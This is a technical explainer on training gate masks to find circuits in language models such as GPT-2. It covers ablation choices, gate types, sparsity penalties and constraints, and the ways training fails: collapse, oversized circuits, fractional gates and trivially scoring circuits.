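# Optimization failures of learned circuit masks and their remedies

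## How a circuit mask is trained

A language model such as GPT-2 assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how the model's parts produce those probabilities. Many of its explanations are circuits. A circuit is a subset of the model's components, or of the connections between them, that a researcher claims carries out a particular task. It is faithful if its outputs closely match the full model's on that task, and it is only useful if it is also small.

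Researchers first found circuits by hand, one experiment at a time. A newer approach trains a mask, which is a set of gates, one for each component or connection in the model. Each gate is a trainable number that keeps its part of the model when set to one and removes it when set to zero. Gradient descent adjusts all the gates together while the model's own weights stay frozen.

### The task and the graph

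The usual test case is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases across 100,000 generated sentences. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour by hand to 26 attention heads.

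GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and one MLP, which processes each position separately. Together with the input and the output, these make 158 nodes, the count in *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025). Every node adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and later nodes read from that total. So the input to a node is a sum of the outputs of earlier nodes, and an edge is one term in that sum.

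The number of edges depends on which nodes feed which, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule. A head reads from everything in earlier layers, an MLP also reads from the heads in its own layer, and the output reads from everything. Each head is usually given three separate inputs (query, key and value, which together determine where the head looks and what it copies). The heads then account for 31,320 edges, the MLPs for 1,014 and the output for 157, for a total of 32,491, which matches the figure in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024).

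### What replaces a removed edge

Take the edge from head 9 in layer 9 to the output. This is one of the heads that copy "Mary" into the prediction. Removing the edge means putting something else in its place in the sum, and there are three common choices:

- Zero ablation: the output receives nothing from the head.
- Mean ablation: the output receives the head's average activation over a set of reference sentences. Wang and colleagues use sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the average still carries the fact that a name belongs here but not which name.
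- Interchange ablation: the output receives what the head produced on a corrupted prompt. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.

Researchers disagree about which ablation to use. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later nodes may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, so removing it can damage the model for reasons unrelated to names. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer interchange ablation for similar reasons. But ACDC, their automated search, did poorly on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs until they switched to zeros, after which it recovered the right circuits perfectly.

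Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, defend zero ablation and use it in their method, DiscoGP. They compared the activations on IOI edges before and after replacement and found a cosine similarity of 0.996 for interchange ablation and 0.943 for mean ablation, against 0.597 when they swapped in an unrelated sentence. They conclude that the replaced edges still leak a lot of task information. This may not follow, because the clean and corrupted prompts differ in a single name. Nearly everything about them should be similar, and the small remaining difference may be exactly what determines the answer. Their accuracy test is stronger evidence. ACDC's IOI circuit picked the right name 51.6% of the time, close to chance, when everything outside it was set to zero.

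A circuit found by interchange ablation explains the difference between two prompts, but it may be unable to do the task alone. A subgraph that can do the task with everything else set to zero is called a sheaf, a term Chen and colleagues credit to DiscoGP. The choice of ablation also has a large effect on circuit size. Running ACDC on IOI at one fixed threshold, Chen and colleagues got 353 edges on average with interchange ablation and 2,195 with zero ablation.

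### The search problem

Write $m_e$ for the gate on edge $e$ and $n$ for the number of edges. For a clean prompt $x$ and its corrupted partner $\tilde{x}$, the problem is

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^n} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde{x})}\Big[ D\big(p_{\text{full}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_m(\cdot \mid x, \tilde{x})\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_e m_e \le d .$$

Here $p_{\text{full}}$ is the full model's distribution over next tokens, $p_m$ is the circuit's, and $d$ is the maximum density, where density is the share of edges the circuit keeps. $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is usually the KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) states the problem in essentially this form.

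Trying every mask is infeasible because GPT-2 small has $2^{32{,}491}$ of them, a number with 9,781 digits. Even if the circuit's size is fixed in advance at 1,000 edges, the number of possible masks has more than 1,900 digits.

Edges can be tested one by one, but this misses how they interact. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that copy the name to the output only after the usual heads are removed, so removing one head can have little effect even if the model normally relies on it. ACDC partially handles this by working backward from the output, edge by edge, and permanently removing an edge if doing so raises the KL divergence by less than a threshold. Each test therefore accounts for earlier removals but not later ones. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is cruder but takes much less compute, because it uses gradients to estimate every edge's individual effect at once. More recently,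 *MechRL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a policy that removes edges in sequence.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared ACDC and EAP with their own gradient-trained mask, Edge Pruning, on 200 IOI examples at a density of 3.4%. ACDC reached a KL divergence of 0.92 in 18,783 seconds, and EAP reached 3.47 in 21 seconds. Edge Pruning reached 0.25 in 2,756 seconds, and its running time hardly grew with more data (3,042 seconds for 100,000 examples). The developers made these measurements themselves, on a task where their method does especially well, and they report a smaller advantage on simpler tasks. Even so, the results illustrate the basic case for training a mask, which is that gradient descent can weigh all the edges against each other in a manageable amount of time.

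### The loss and the training loop

Gradient descent needs gates that can move by small amounts, so the trained object is a relaxed model, in which gates may take any value from zero to one. Its loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{size}} .$$

The matching term rewards agreement with the full model. Edge Pruning uses the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. DiscoGP uses the negative log-probability of the full model's own answer, because Yu and colleagues think a circuit for one task should not be penalized for differences in unrelated predictions. On IOI, DiscoGP's term depends only on the probability the circuit gives to the name the full model predicts, while Edge Pruning's also depends on the probabilities it gives to other words, such as "the" or "him". DiscoGP also adds a completeness term, which pushes the model towards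 chance performance when the circuit is removed.

The size term is typically the expected share of open gates, weighted by $\lambda$. Edge Pruning instead sets a target for the share of edges removed and raises it from zero on a fixed schedule. It penalises the mask's distance from this target with two multipliers that adjust during training to enforce it.

In each training step of Edge Pruning on IOI, the program runs the full model on the corrupted prompts and stores every node's output. It then draws a value for every gate, runs the model on the clean prompts with those gates in place, computes the loss and backpropagates the gradient to the gate parameters. Bhaskar and colleagues run 3,000 steps with 32 prompts each, which takes about 45 minutes on one GPU. After training, a threshold sets every gate to exactly zero or one, which gives the binarized circuit that the researcher studies.

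### Types of gate

In the formulas below, $\theta$ is the trainable parameter of one gate, $\tau$ is the temperature (lower is sharper), and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid.

The plain sigmoid gate is the simplest:

$$m = \sigma(\theta/\tau).$$

A deterministic soft mask is smooth, but it never equals zero or one for any finite $\theta$. One response is to lower the temperature during training so that the mask gradually hardens. *NeuroSurgeon* (2023), a software toolkit for finding subnetworks, includes a method that does this.

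The hard concrete gate comes from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, who wanted to prune a network while training its weights. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, applied it to a frozen pretrained model, and Edge Pruning puts it on edges. It adds random noise, stretches the result slightly beyond the unit interval and clips it:

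$$\varepsilon = \log\frac{u}{1-u}, \quad u \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1),$$
$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon + \theta}{\tau}\right), \qquad \bar{s} = 1.2\,s - 0.1, \qquad m = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s})).$$

The stretch maps $s$ from the interval $(0,1)$ to $(-0.1, 1.1)$. Any $s$ below 1/12 is then clipped to exactly 0 and any $s$ above 11/12 to exactly 1, so the gate takes both values with positive probability. Clipped draws pass no gradient to $\theta$, but draws that land between 0 and 1 do. The probability that the gate is open has a closed form, $\sigma(\theta + \tau \log 11)$, and summing it over the gates gives a size term with a usable gradient. After training, Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and use $\min(1, \max(0, 1.2\,\sigma(\theta) - 0.1))$. This value is still a fraction when $\theta$ is between about −2.4 and 2.4, so circuit work also needs a rounding step.

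Papers print the temperature differently, and the difference is not cosmetic. Louizos and colleagues divide both the noise and $\theta$ by it, as above, and *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) has the same form. The formula in the Edge Pruning paper scales only the noise:

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\,\varepsilon + \theta\right).$$

Bhaskar and colleagues call 2/3 the temperature, but their printed Edge Pruning formula multiplies the noise by it, whereas Louizos and colleagues divide by it. Up to a rescaling of $\theta$, the printed formula matches the original gate at a temperature of 3/2. For a gate at $\theta = 0$, about 34% of draws are exactly zero or one with $\tau = 2/3$ in the original convention, but only about 5% are under the printed formula. Anyone reproducing a result should check this line in the code rather than copy the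 number from the paper.

DiscoGP uses a Gumbel-sigmoid gate:

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta - \log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}}{\tau}\right), \qquad U_1, U_2 \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1).$$

This looks different, but the noise term has the same logistic distribution as $\varepsilon$. The gate is in effect a hard concrete gate without the stretch and the clip, so $s$ is always strictly between zero and one. DiscoGP gets its exact values from the straight-through estimator:

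$$m = \big[\mathbb{1}(s > 0.5) - s\big]_{\text{detach}} + s ,$$

where the program treats the bracket marked "detach" as a constant when it computes gradients. A straight-through estimator uses a zero-or-one gate in the forward pass, so the model runs as a genuine circuit at every step. In the backward pass it uses the gradient of the smooth gate $s$, because the jump from zero to one has no useful gradient of its own. With this gate the chance of being open is exactly $\sigma(\theta)$, and DiscoGP's size term is the average of that quantity over the gates. The price, as Louizos and colleagues note, is a biased gradient.

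### What a fractional gate does to the model

Edge Pruning has no straight-through step, so its gates do take fractional values in the forward pass. Let $y_j$ be the output of node $j$ in the current run, $\tilde{y}_j$ its stored output on the corrupted prompt, and $f_i$ the function that node $i$ computes. Then

$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j \text{ upstream of } i} \big[\, m_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - m_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \,\big]\Big).$$

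The edge carries the current activation when $m_{ji} = 1$ and the corrupted one when $m_{ji} = 0$, which is ordinary interchange ablation. At $m_{ji} = 0.6$, the edge from head 9 in layer 9 carries 60% of the head's output for the sentence about John plus 40% of its output for the sentence about Sally.

A gate strictly between zero and one puts a blend of the clean and corrupted terms on its edge. In a binarized circuit, each edge carries either the clean term or the corrupted one, though a node may still sum clean terms from some edges and corrupted terms from others. Because $f_i$ is nonlinear, a node's response to a blend is generally not the same blend of its responses to the clean and corrupted terms. A low loss in the relaxed model therefore doesn't guarantee a low loss after rounding, unless the gates have already reached zero or one on their own.

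Training a mask can fail in four ways. Gates can stop between zero and one, which leaves it unclear whether their edges belong to the circuit. The binarized circuit can behave differently from the relaxed model it came from, a difference measured by the discretization gap, which is the binarized circuit's loss minus the relaxed model's loss. Another random seed can give a different circuit for the same task. The circuit can also be empty or too large to explain anything.

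## Circuits that come out empty or far too large

A circuit of the wrong size is the easiest of these failures to notice, because counting the edges reveals it. Whether a mask ends up empty or far too large depends on how the two terms of the loss balance during training. An example with two gates is enough to show how that balance changes.

### A chain of two gates

Suppose the task depends on a path of two edges, one after the other, and the path transmits its signal in proportion to the product of the gates $x$ and $y$. Take the loss

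$$L(x,y) = (1-xy)^2 + c\,(x+y), \qquad 0 \le x, y \le 1 .$$

The first part is the matching term, which is zero when both gates are fully open. The second is the size term, where $c$ is the penalty for each open gate. If every gate is exactly zero or one, the loss is $2c$ with both edges, 1 with neither, and $1+c$ with only one, since one edge alone transmits nothing. So the best of these circuits has both edges whenever $c$ is below 0.5.

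Gradient descent may not find it. The slope for $x$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = -2y\,(1-xy) + c ,$$

and the slope for $y$ is the same with the letters exchanged. The task's contribution to each gate's gradient has the other gate as a factor. If $y$ is shut, opening $x$ does nothing for the task, and only the size term acts on it. The all-off state is therefore a local minimum for every positive $c$, however cheap the gates are.

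Gates that start equal stay equal, and the two terms balance when $2g(1-g^2) = c$, where $g$ is the gates' common value. At $c = 0.4$ this equation has two solutions, about 0.21 and 0.88. Gates that start below the first fall to zero, where the loss is 1, and gates that start above it settle near the second, where the loss is 0.75. The left side of the equation is at most about 0.77, so if $c$ is larger than that, gates that start equal all fall to zero.

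| Price $c$ | Equal gates starting below this fall to zero | The others settle near | Loss where they settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 1.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 1.24 |
| 0.8 | (all collapse) | – | – |

At 0.6 and 0.7, the circuit comes out too large instead. The empty circuit would now have a lower loss, at 1, but gates that started open stay open. The same loss function can thus give a circuit that is too small or too large, depending on where training began.

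The sparsity penalty $c$ also controls circuit size poorly. Raising $c$ from zero to 0.77 lowers the gates only from 1 to 0.58, but a slightly larger $c$ drops them to zero. If a path matters less, so that its matching term has weight $w$, its gates drop to zero just above $c = 0.77w$. A network in which many paths matter about equally could therefore lose them all at nearly the same value of $c$.

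Longer paths are more fragile. Four gates in a row with a penalty of 0.2 each have the same total penalty when fully open, 0.8, as two gates at 0.4, but equal gates now have to start above about 0.47 to stay open. Random gates have the same problem. If each of two gates is a switch that is open with probability $p$, the expected loss is $1 - p^2 + 2cp$, where $c$ is the penalty per gate. The tipping point is at $p = c$, which for $c = 0.4$ is higher than it was for two non-random gates.

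A single open gate can be enough to reopen a shut partner, though. At $c = 0.4$, gates that start at 0.9 and 0.05 both end near 0.88, because the open gate passes a strong gradient to the shut one. An edge that the task doesn't use gets no task gradient, so any positive penalty closes it. This is a reason to start with every gate open and raise the penalty slowly, which should remove the useless edges while the useful paths stay open.

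### Collapse and the starting level

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe a collapse of this kind in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code with most weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest models, as few as one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Their usual method keeps only the largest weights after each step. For comparison, they tried hard concrete gates on a toy language task. The gates often switched off all the model's weights, especially under a strong size penalty, and the model could not learn any further.

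They clipped the size penalty at a fixed minimum, below which removing more weights no longer reduces it. In the two-gate chain, this means setting $c$ to zero near the all-off state, so that gates that are still even slightly open can grow back. They also initialized the gates with a mixture of values at a set sparsity, instead of the roughly equal values that Louizos and colleagues had used. Even with both changes, the gates gave slightly higher loss than the usual method at every sparsity.

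This was model training, in which weights and gates change together, so we can't infer from it how often circuit search in a frozen model collapses. Gao and colleagues also tried the same technique for pruning finished models down to circuits, but it didn't beat their own pruning method. They don't say whether collapse was the reason.

Their own method gives every node a parameter and keeps the node when the parameter is above zero. The parameters start around 0.1, with random noise of standard deviation 0.01, so practically every node starts just inside the circuit. The program also keeps each parameter between −1 and 1. At the initial temperature, the smooth gate that supplies the gradient is still about 80% as steep at −1 as at zero, so a removed node remains responsive if the nodes it works with are open. If those nodes are shut too, the chain's problem returns.

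The initial penalty is 0.0001 per node, so keeping a node is worthwhile only if it lowers the task loss by more than that. A thousand nodes add a penalty of 0.1, which is moderate compared with the finished circuit's target task loss of 0.15. These values are only starting points for a search over settings.

### Fixed penalties

Without a penalty on circuit size, a mask that keeps the full model is a perfect solution. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026), which learns to transfer circuits from one model to another, calls this the trivial solution and adds a penalty on the average gate to prevent it. A size penalty can also limit overfitting. In an ablation from *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), a circuit from last-layer features to the prediction reached 99.4% accuracy in training and 71.1% on test data without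 a penalty. A penalty weight of 0.00001 raised test accuracy to 72.8%, and larger weights lowered both training and test accuracy.

The penalty weight is hard to choose, which was well known in network compression before circuit researchers took up the method. In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) applied hard concrete gates with a fixed penalty to ResNet-50, an image classifier. Across hundreds of runs, they got either full accuracy with nothing removed or a sparse network that did about as well as random guessing. On a translation transformer, the technique worked well at low and middle sparsities but did worse than deleting the smallest weights at high ones.

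In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) measured how the share of active gates in a ResNet18 changed with the penalty weight. The share stayed above 80% while the weight rose by several orders of magnitude, then dropped abruptly to below 40%. This resembles the plateau and cliff of the two-gate chain, but they did not test whether it has the same cause.

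They replaced the penalty with a constraint, namely that the expected density must not exceed a target $\epsilon$. A multiplier $\lambda$ takes the place of the fixed weight, and after each step the program updates it by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{density} - \epsilon)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate. While the network is too dense, $\lambda$ grows until the pressure is strong enough to remove gates. On ResNet-50, targets of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% gave densities of 90.4%, 70.8%, 50.2% and 30.3%. The best classification error rose from 24.7% to 29.7% over that range.

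Besides using a constraint, Gallego-Posada and colleagues gave the gates a higher learning rate and stopped applying weight decay to them. They say these two changes let them make residual networks sparse without ruining them, so the fixed penalty was probably not the only cause of the ResNet-50 failure that Gale and colleagues reported. The argument for constraints is that they give control over size, which circuit search needs.

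A density constraint can also prune too much. By the time the density reaches its target, $\lambda$ has accumulated every earlier violation, and it keeps removing gates until it slowly decreases. Gallego-Posada and colleagues therefore reset $\lambda$ to zero as soon as the constraint holds. In their test on a small digit classifier with a 30% target, this stopped the excess pruning and let training return to the task, at the risk of ending slightly above the target density.

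*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning generally, recommends the same kind of method because it only requires replacing fixed coefficients with adaptive multipliers. Many circuit papers still use a fixed penalty weight. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses values from 0.7 to 0.95, chosen for each task and model through a few preliminary runs. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) trained one mask for each penalty weight and picked the weight that gave about ten components, roughly the smallest number that still scored well.

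Such a sweep also shows how much less faithful the circuit becomes to the full model as it shrinks. In *IBCircuit* (2026), raising the weight on IOI gave sparser circuits and a higher KL divergence. At the smallest node counts in its comparison, every method's circuit was far from the full model. A bad result at a very small size may therefore mean that no good circuit of that size exists, in which case better optimization won't help.

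### The size target in Edge Pruning

The rising target in Edge Pruning is a constraint of this kind. Write $s$ for the current sparsity, the share of edges removed, and $t$ for the sparsity that the program is aiming at. The size term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{size}} = \lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2 .$$

The linear term pushes towards higher sparsity with strength $\lambda_1$, regardless of the size of the shortfall $t - s$. Gradient ascent raises $\lambda_1$ while the circuit is too dense and lowers it when the circuit is too sparse. The squared term pushes with strength $2\lambda_2(t-s)$, which shrinks as the circuit nears the target and reverses direction if the circuit becomes too sparse. $\lambda_2$ can only grow, because its gradient is a square.

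Each term makes up for a weakness in the other. With the squared term alone, the mask would stop short of the target, where the term's weakening pressure equals the opposing pressure from the task loss, and it would lag behind the target throughout its rise. Bhaskar and colleagues say that $\lambda_1$ prevents this lag by letting the mask overshoot the target.

In the two-gate chain, no fixed penalty weight can hold both gates at 0.3. The right $\lambda_1$ balances the gradients there, but the balance is unstable, so a small disturbance sends the gates up or down. Adding the squared term makes the balance stable once $\lambda_2$ exceeds about 1.5.

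In the GPT-2 experiments, $t$ rises linearly over the first 2,500 of the 3,000 steps. With a final target of 1.1, the number of edges to remove grows by about 14 at each of these steps. The first edges removed should be those that matter least to the task, and the rest have time to adjust to each removal.

Runs usually end slightly below the target $t$, so Bhaskar and colleagues recommend setting it above one to reach very high sparsity. But no mask can remove more than all the edges, so with a target of 1.1 the constraint is impossible to satisfy from about step 2,270 onwards, and nothing stops $\lambda_1$ from growing. The term then acts as a penalty that increases until training ends, and the final circuit size depends on the number of steps and the multipliers' learning rate as well as on $t$. Targets above one can still work. On CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, a target of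 1.2 led to circuits of 1,041 and 1,464 edges out of 3.9 million, with accuracy on Boolean expressions less than three points below the full model's.

### Runs that stall at high density

Bhaskar and colleagues first put gates only on edges, and their runs tended to get stuck at low sparsity. They then added a gate for every node, which multiplies the gates of all the edges leaving it. In GPT-2 small, closing the gate of one first-layer head removes 409 edges at once. They say this lets training discard unimportant components quickly, but they give no figures for the improvement. In preliminary runs on a small Llama model, they reached even higher sparsity by giving the node gates their own size target.

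The drawback of node gates is that an edge now depends on the product of two gates, so its edge gate gets no gradient from the task while its node gate is shut. Node gates help against circuits that are too large by making it easier to remove a whole component, but this also makes it easier to lose one by accident.

The paper describes its GPT-2 setup inconsistently. The main text applies the size term to edge gates only, but the appendix lists separate node targets of 0.68 to 0.72. According to the appendix, these targets came from a few pilot runs, and a proper search would probably improve the results.

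The compiled program "reverse", a three-layer transformer that reverses a list, needed more adjustment. Bhaskar and colleagues found that they could easily prune too little or too much, depending on the learning rate of the multipliers. They kept $\lambda_1$ at zero for both compiled programs. The other program, which computes the proportion of x's in a list, needed 720 steps, with a multiplier learning rate of 0.0001 and an edge target of 0.92. For "reverse", they used 6,000 steps and let the target rise through the first 5,900. This slower schedule allowed them to use a learning rate ten times higher and a target of 1.02, and the run recovered exactly the correct circuit in under five minutes.

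A longer schedule is easy to try when circuit size swings between empty and far too large. Over- and under-pruning are obvious in a compiled program because its correct circuit is known, but GPT-2 has no comparable reference to tune against.

### Fixing the size at every step

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, drop the size term altogether. At each training step their program draws a budget $k$ at random, between one and one less than the number of components $n$. It then sets every gate to

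$$m_i = \sigma(S_i + c_k), \qquad \text{with } c_k \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i m_i = k .$$

Here $S_i$ is the trainable score of component $i$, and $c_k$ is a shift shared by all components. Because the gates must add up to $k$, they can't all close or all open, and there is no sparsity penalty to tune. Training learns the order in which components should enter the circuit, so a researcher can read off a circuit of any size from one run.

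Arora and colleagues compared this method with two mask methods that do use a size term, one with hard concrete gates and one with sigmoid gates and a fixed penalty. Those two need a separate mask for each circuit size, so covering the same range of sizes takes about 50 times as much computation. Their own method has settings too, but for circuits made of whole heads and MLPs they had to tune only the learning rate, and a wide range of values worked. The methods differ in their gates as well as in how they control size, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the result comes from the budget.

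### How much searching a result may need

Published circuits don't show how many failed runs came before them, but Gao and colleagues report their tuning budget. For each combination of model and task, they ran an automated search over the penalty on circuit size, the mask's starting level, learning rate, temperature and other settings. Each search had 32 rounds of 8 pruning runs, or 256 runs, which comes to 5,120 runs per model across 20 tasks. Results were generally poor in the first rounds and much better towards the end.

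This much tuning is probably near the upper end of what people do, and the pruning method has an unusual number of settings. But it does mean that one disappointing run with default settings is weak evidence against a method, or against the existence of a small circuit. For the same reason, comparisons between methods are hard to interpret unless each had a similar amount of tuning.

Even after this search, the circuits kept some nodes with a negligible effect on the loss, which Gao and colleagues removed by hand. They studied three circuits closely and spent about a working day on each, including this cleanup. For a circuit that counts nested brackets they also removed a few redundant parts and rescaled others to compensate, and they warn that rescaling can hide real structure if a researcher uses it freely. The sizes of such hand-finished circuits are partly the researcher's work and shouldn't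 count as the output of mask training. (Adjusting the threshold after training is another way to change the size.)

### Small circuits that score well trivially

At very low density, a circuit may get a good score without doing the task. In the greater-than task, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" and should continue with a number above 43. The standard score is the probability of all later years minus the probability of all earlier ones. A circuit that answers "99" to every prompt gets a perfect score, even though it ignores the starting year.

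To detect circuits that always answer "99", Bhaskar and colleagues also compute a score from only the ten years on either side of the starting year. For 1743, they subtract the probability of 33 to 42 from that of 44 to 53, so a circuit that always answers "99" scores zero. They also compare how the circuit and the full model rank all hundred possible endings, because a circuit with a constant answer can't reproduce the full model's ranking.

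Averages can also mislead. One of their circuits for choosing between "he" and "she" keeps 0.21% of the edges. On average it favours the correct pronoun by a logit difference (the log of the ratio between the two probabilities) of 0.97, but it picks the right pronoun only 55% of the time. A circuit that always prefers "he" could get similar results. If it favoured "he" by 2.5 after male names and by 0.5 after female names, its average would be 1.0 and its accuracy 50%. Reporting accuracy next to the average is enough to reveal the problem.

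KL divergence is also hard to interpret without a reference point. On IOI, randomly choosing between the two names gives about 0.69, and ACDC's sparsest circuits scored worse than that. The empty circuit is another useful reference because, under interchange ablation, it returns the model's answer to the corrupted prompt. If the corruption leaves "Mary" and "John" equally likely, the empty circuit would score close to 0.69.

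The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark defines its faithfulness score as zero for the empty circuit and one for the full model. Its main measure is the area under this score as the circuit grows from 0.1% of the components to all of them. Arora and colleagues point out that ordering the components randomly still gives an area of about 0.25, because the circuit eventually includes everything. The faithfulness score can also rise far above one because the logit difference is unbounded.

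Their own method leads the benchmark with 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so the high score means the circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the model does. That may help locate important components, but the circuits aren't faithful in the sense of matching the model's outputs. Arora and colleagues add a second measure of how often the circuit favours the right answer, with more weight given to small circuits.

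Sometimes the training objective has a trivial solution. Davies and colleagues searched the model LLaMA-13B for the components that fetch a variable's value in simple sums. They trained a mask to select components, then replaced the activations of those components with the ones from a second prompt, in which the variable has a different value. The output should then change to the second prompt's answer. Training the mask on this test alone selected ten components that passed it 93% of the time.

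All ten were MLPs, most of them in late layers, and a second test suggested that they carried the finished answer instead of the variable's value. In that test, the other prompt differed only in its operation, such as subtraction instead of addition, so the replacement should have left the output unchanged. It did so only 11% of the time. Training on both tests gave ten mostly different components, nine of them attention heads in the middle of the model, which passed the two tests 84% and 82% of the time. Davies and colleagues also spread the first digits of the answers evenly from 1 to 9, so that a constant answer would rarely be right.

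The ablation method can make a circuit look smaller than it is. In one of Gao and colleagues' Python tasks, the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so under interchange ablation the parts that copy the name keep their correct activations even when the mask removes them. The circuit can therefore omit these parts without losing performance on the task. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that this kind of ablation made good scores much easier to get but gave unsatisfying circuits, and they replaced removed nodes with their average activation over the training data instead. When they did the reverse and removed only the circuit, the full model's performance on the tasks fell sharply.

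## Why gates stop between zero and one

Counting the edges in a circuit assumes that every gate is either open or shut. After training, many gates may have values such as 0.3 or 0.7, even when gradient descent has found the exact minimum of the loss.

### One gate

Suppose the task needs a single edge with gate $z$, and the loss is

$$L(z) = (1-z)^2 + cz .$$

The slope of the loss with respect to the gate value $z$ is $-2(1-z) + c$, which is zero at $z = 1 - c/2$. For $c = 0.4$, the gate settles at 0.8, where the loss is 0.36. The loss would be 0.4 with the gate fully open and 1 with it shut. The fractional value minimizes the relaxed model's loss, so longer training won't change it.

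The gate settles below one because the matching term is flat near $z = 1$, while the size term falls at a constant rate as the gate closes. Moving the gate from 1 to 0.99 raises the matching term by 0.0001 and lowers the size term by 0.004. Real circuit searches start in the same position, with every gate open. The circuit is then the full model, so the KL divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, and must be flat at that point. Even a tiny penalty on the gates' values therefore pulls them below one.

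An L1 penalty is a penalty on the sum of the gates' values. Louizos and colleagues contrast it with the L0 penalty, which counts the nonzero gates. L0 is the same for a gate at 0.8 as for a gate at 1, so partly closing a gate doesn't reduce it. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026), which trains masks over images, makes the same objection to L1, that dimming the whole mask is enough to reduce it. *SafeSeek* (2026), which looks for circuits behind safety behaviour in language models, starts from sigmoid gates with an L1 penalty. It notes that these gates stay continuous, and that rounding them afterwards makes the tested circuit differ from the trained one.

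With only one gate, rounding at a threshold of 0.5 gives the best binarized circuit. The gate settles above 0.5 whenever $c$ is below 1, which is also when an open gate does better than a shut one. This is no longer true when several gates can do the same job.

### Two interchangeable gates

Now suppose two edges carry the same signal and the task needs it only once:

$$L(x,y) = (1 - x - y)^2 + c\,(x+y).$$

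The loss depends only on the sum of the gates. Its slope with respect to each gate is $2(x+y-1) + c$, so each step of gradient descent moves both gates by the same amount and the difference between them stays the same. With $c = 0.4$, descent stops when the sum reaches 0.8.

Gates that start at $(1, 1)$ end at $(0.4, 0.4)$. Rounding at 0.5 then deletes both, although the best binarized circuit keeps one. Gates that start at $(0.9, 0.4)$ end at $(0.65, 0.15)$, and rounding correctly keeps the first and removes the second. The relaxed loss is 0.36 in both cases, so you can't tell from the training curve which one happened.

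More copies make this worse, because if $n$ edges carry the same signal and their gates start equal, each gate ends at $0.8/n$. With ten copies, each gate ends at 0.08, so all ten edges look useless. When the gates are sigmoids of trainable parameters, gradient descent no longer exactly preserves the differences between gates, but equal gates still stay equal unless random noise separates them.

Here each gate makes the other unnecessary, whereas in the previous section's chain each gate was useless without the other. Language models contain plenty of this kind of redundancy. For example, GPT-2 small has backup heads that copy the name only after the usual heads are gone. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) trained gates on the attention heads of four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and concluded that the models contain several small sub-circuits that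 are each sufficient for a task and overlap little. Real heads are rarely exact copies of each other, so the two-gate example exaggerates the tie. But the loss can still be nearly flat along some direction, and then training may end before the gates have separated.

### Gates as volume controls

A fractional gate can also improve the match with the full model. If an edge carries $a$ times the required signal, the matching term is $(1 - az)^2$, which is smallest at $z = 1/a$. For $a = 1.25$, the gate settles at 0.8 even without a size penalty. Pruning could easily create such an excess, because it may remove a component that partly cancelled another's signal in the full model.

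A gate that stops between zero and one adjusts the strength of an edge instead of determining whether the edge belongs to the circuit. With thousands of such gates, training can retune the model rather than select edges from it. If the relaxed model performs well, that retuning may be part of the reason.

Layer normalization gives an extreme case, because GPT-2 rescales each node's input to a standard size before the node uses it. Under zero ablation, multiplying every gate into a node by 0.1 shrinks the input tenfold, and the normalization almost completely undoes the shrinkage. An L1 penalty on those gates therefore falls by 90% while the node's output barely changes. Interchange ablation prevents this particular problem, since at 0.1 the input would be 90% corrupted activations.

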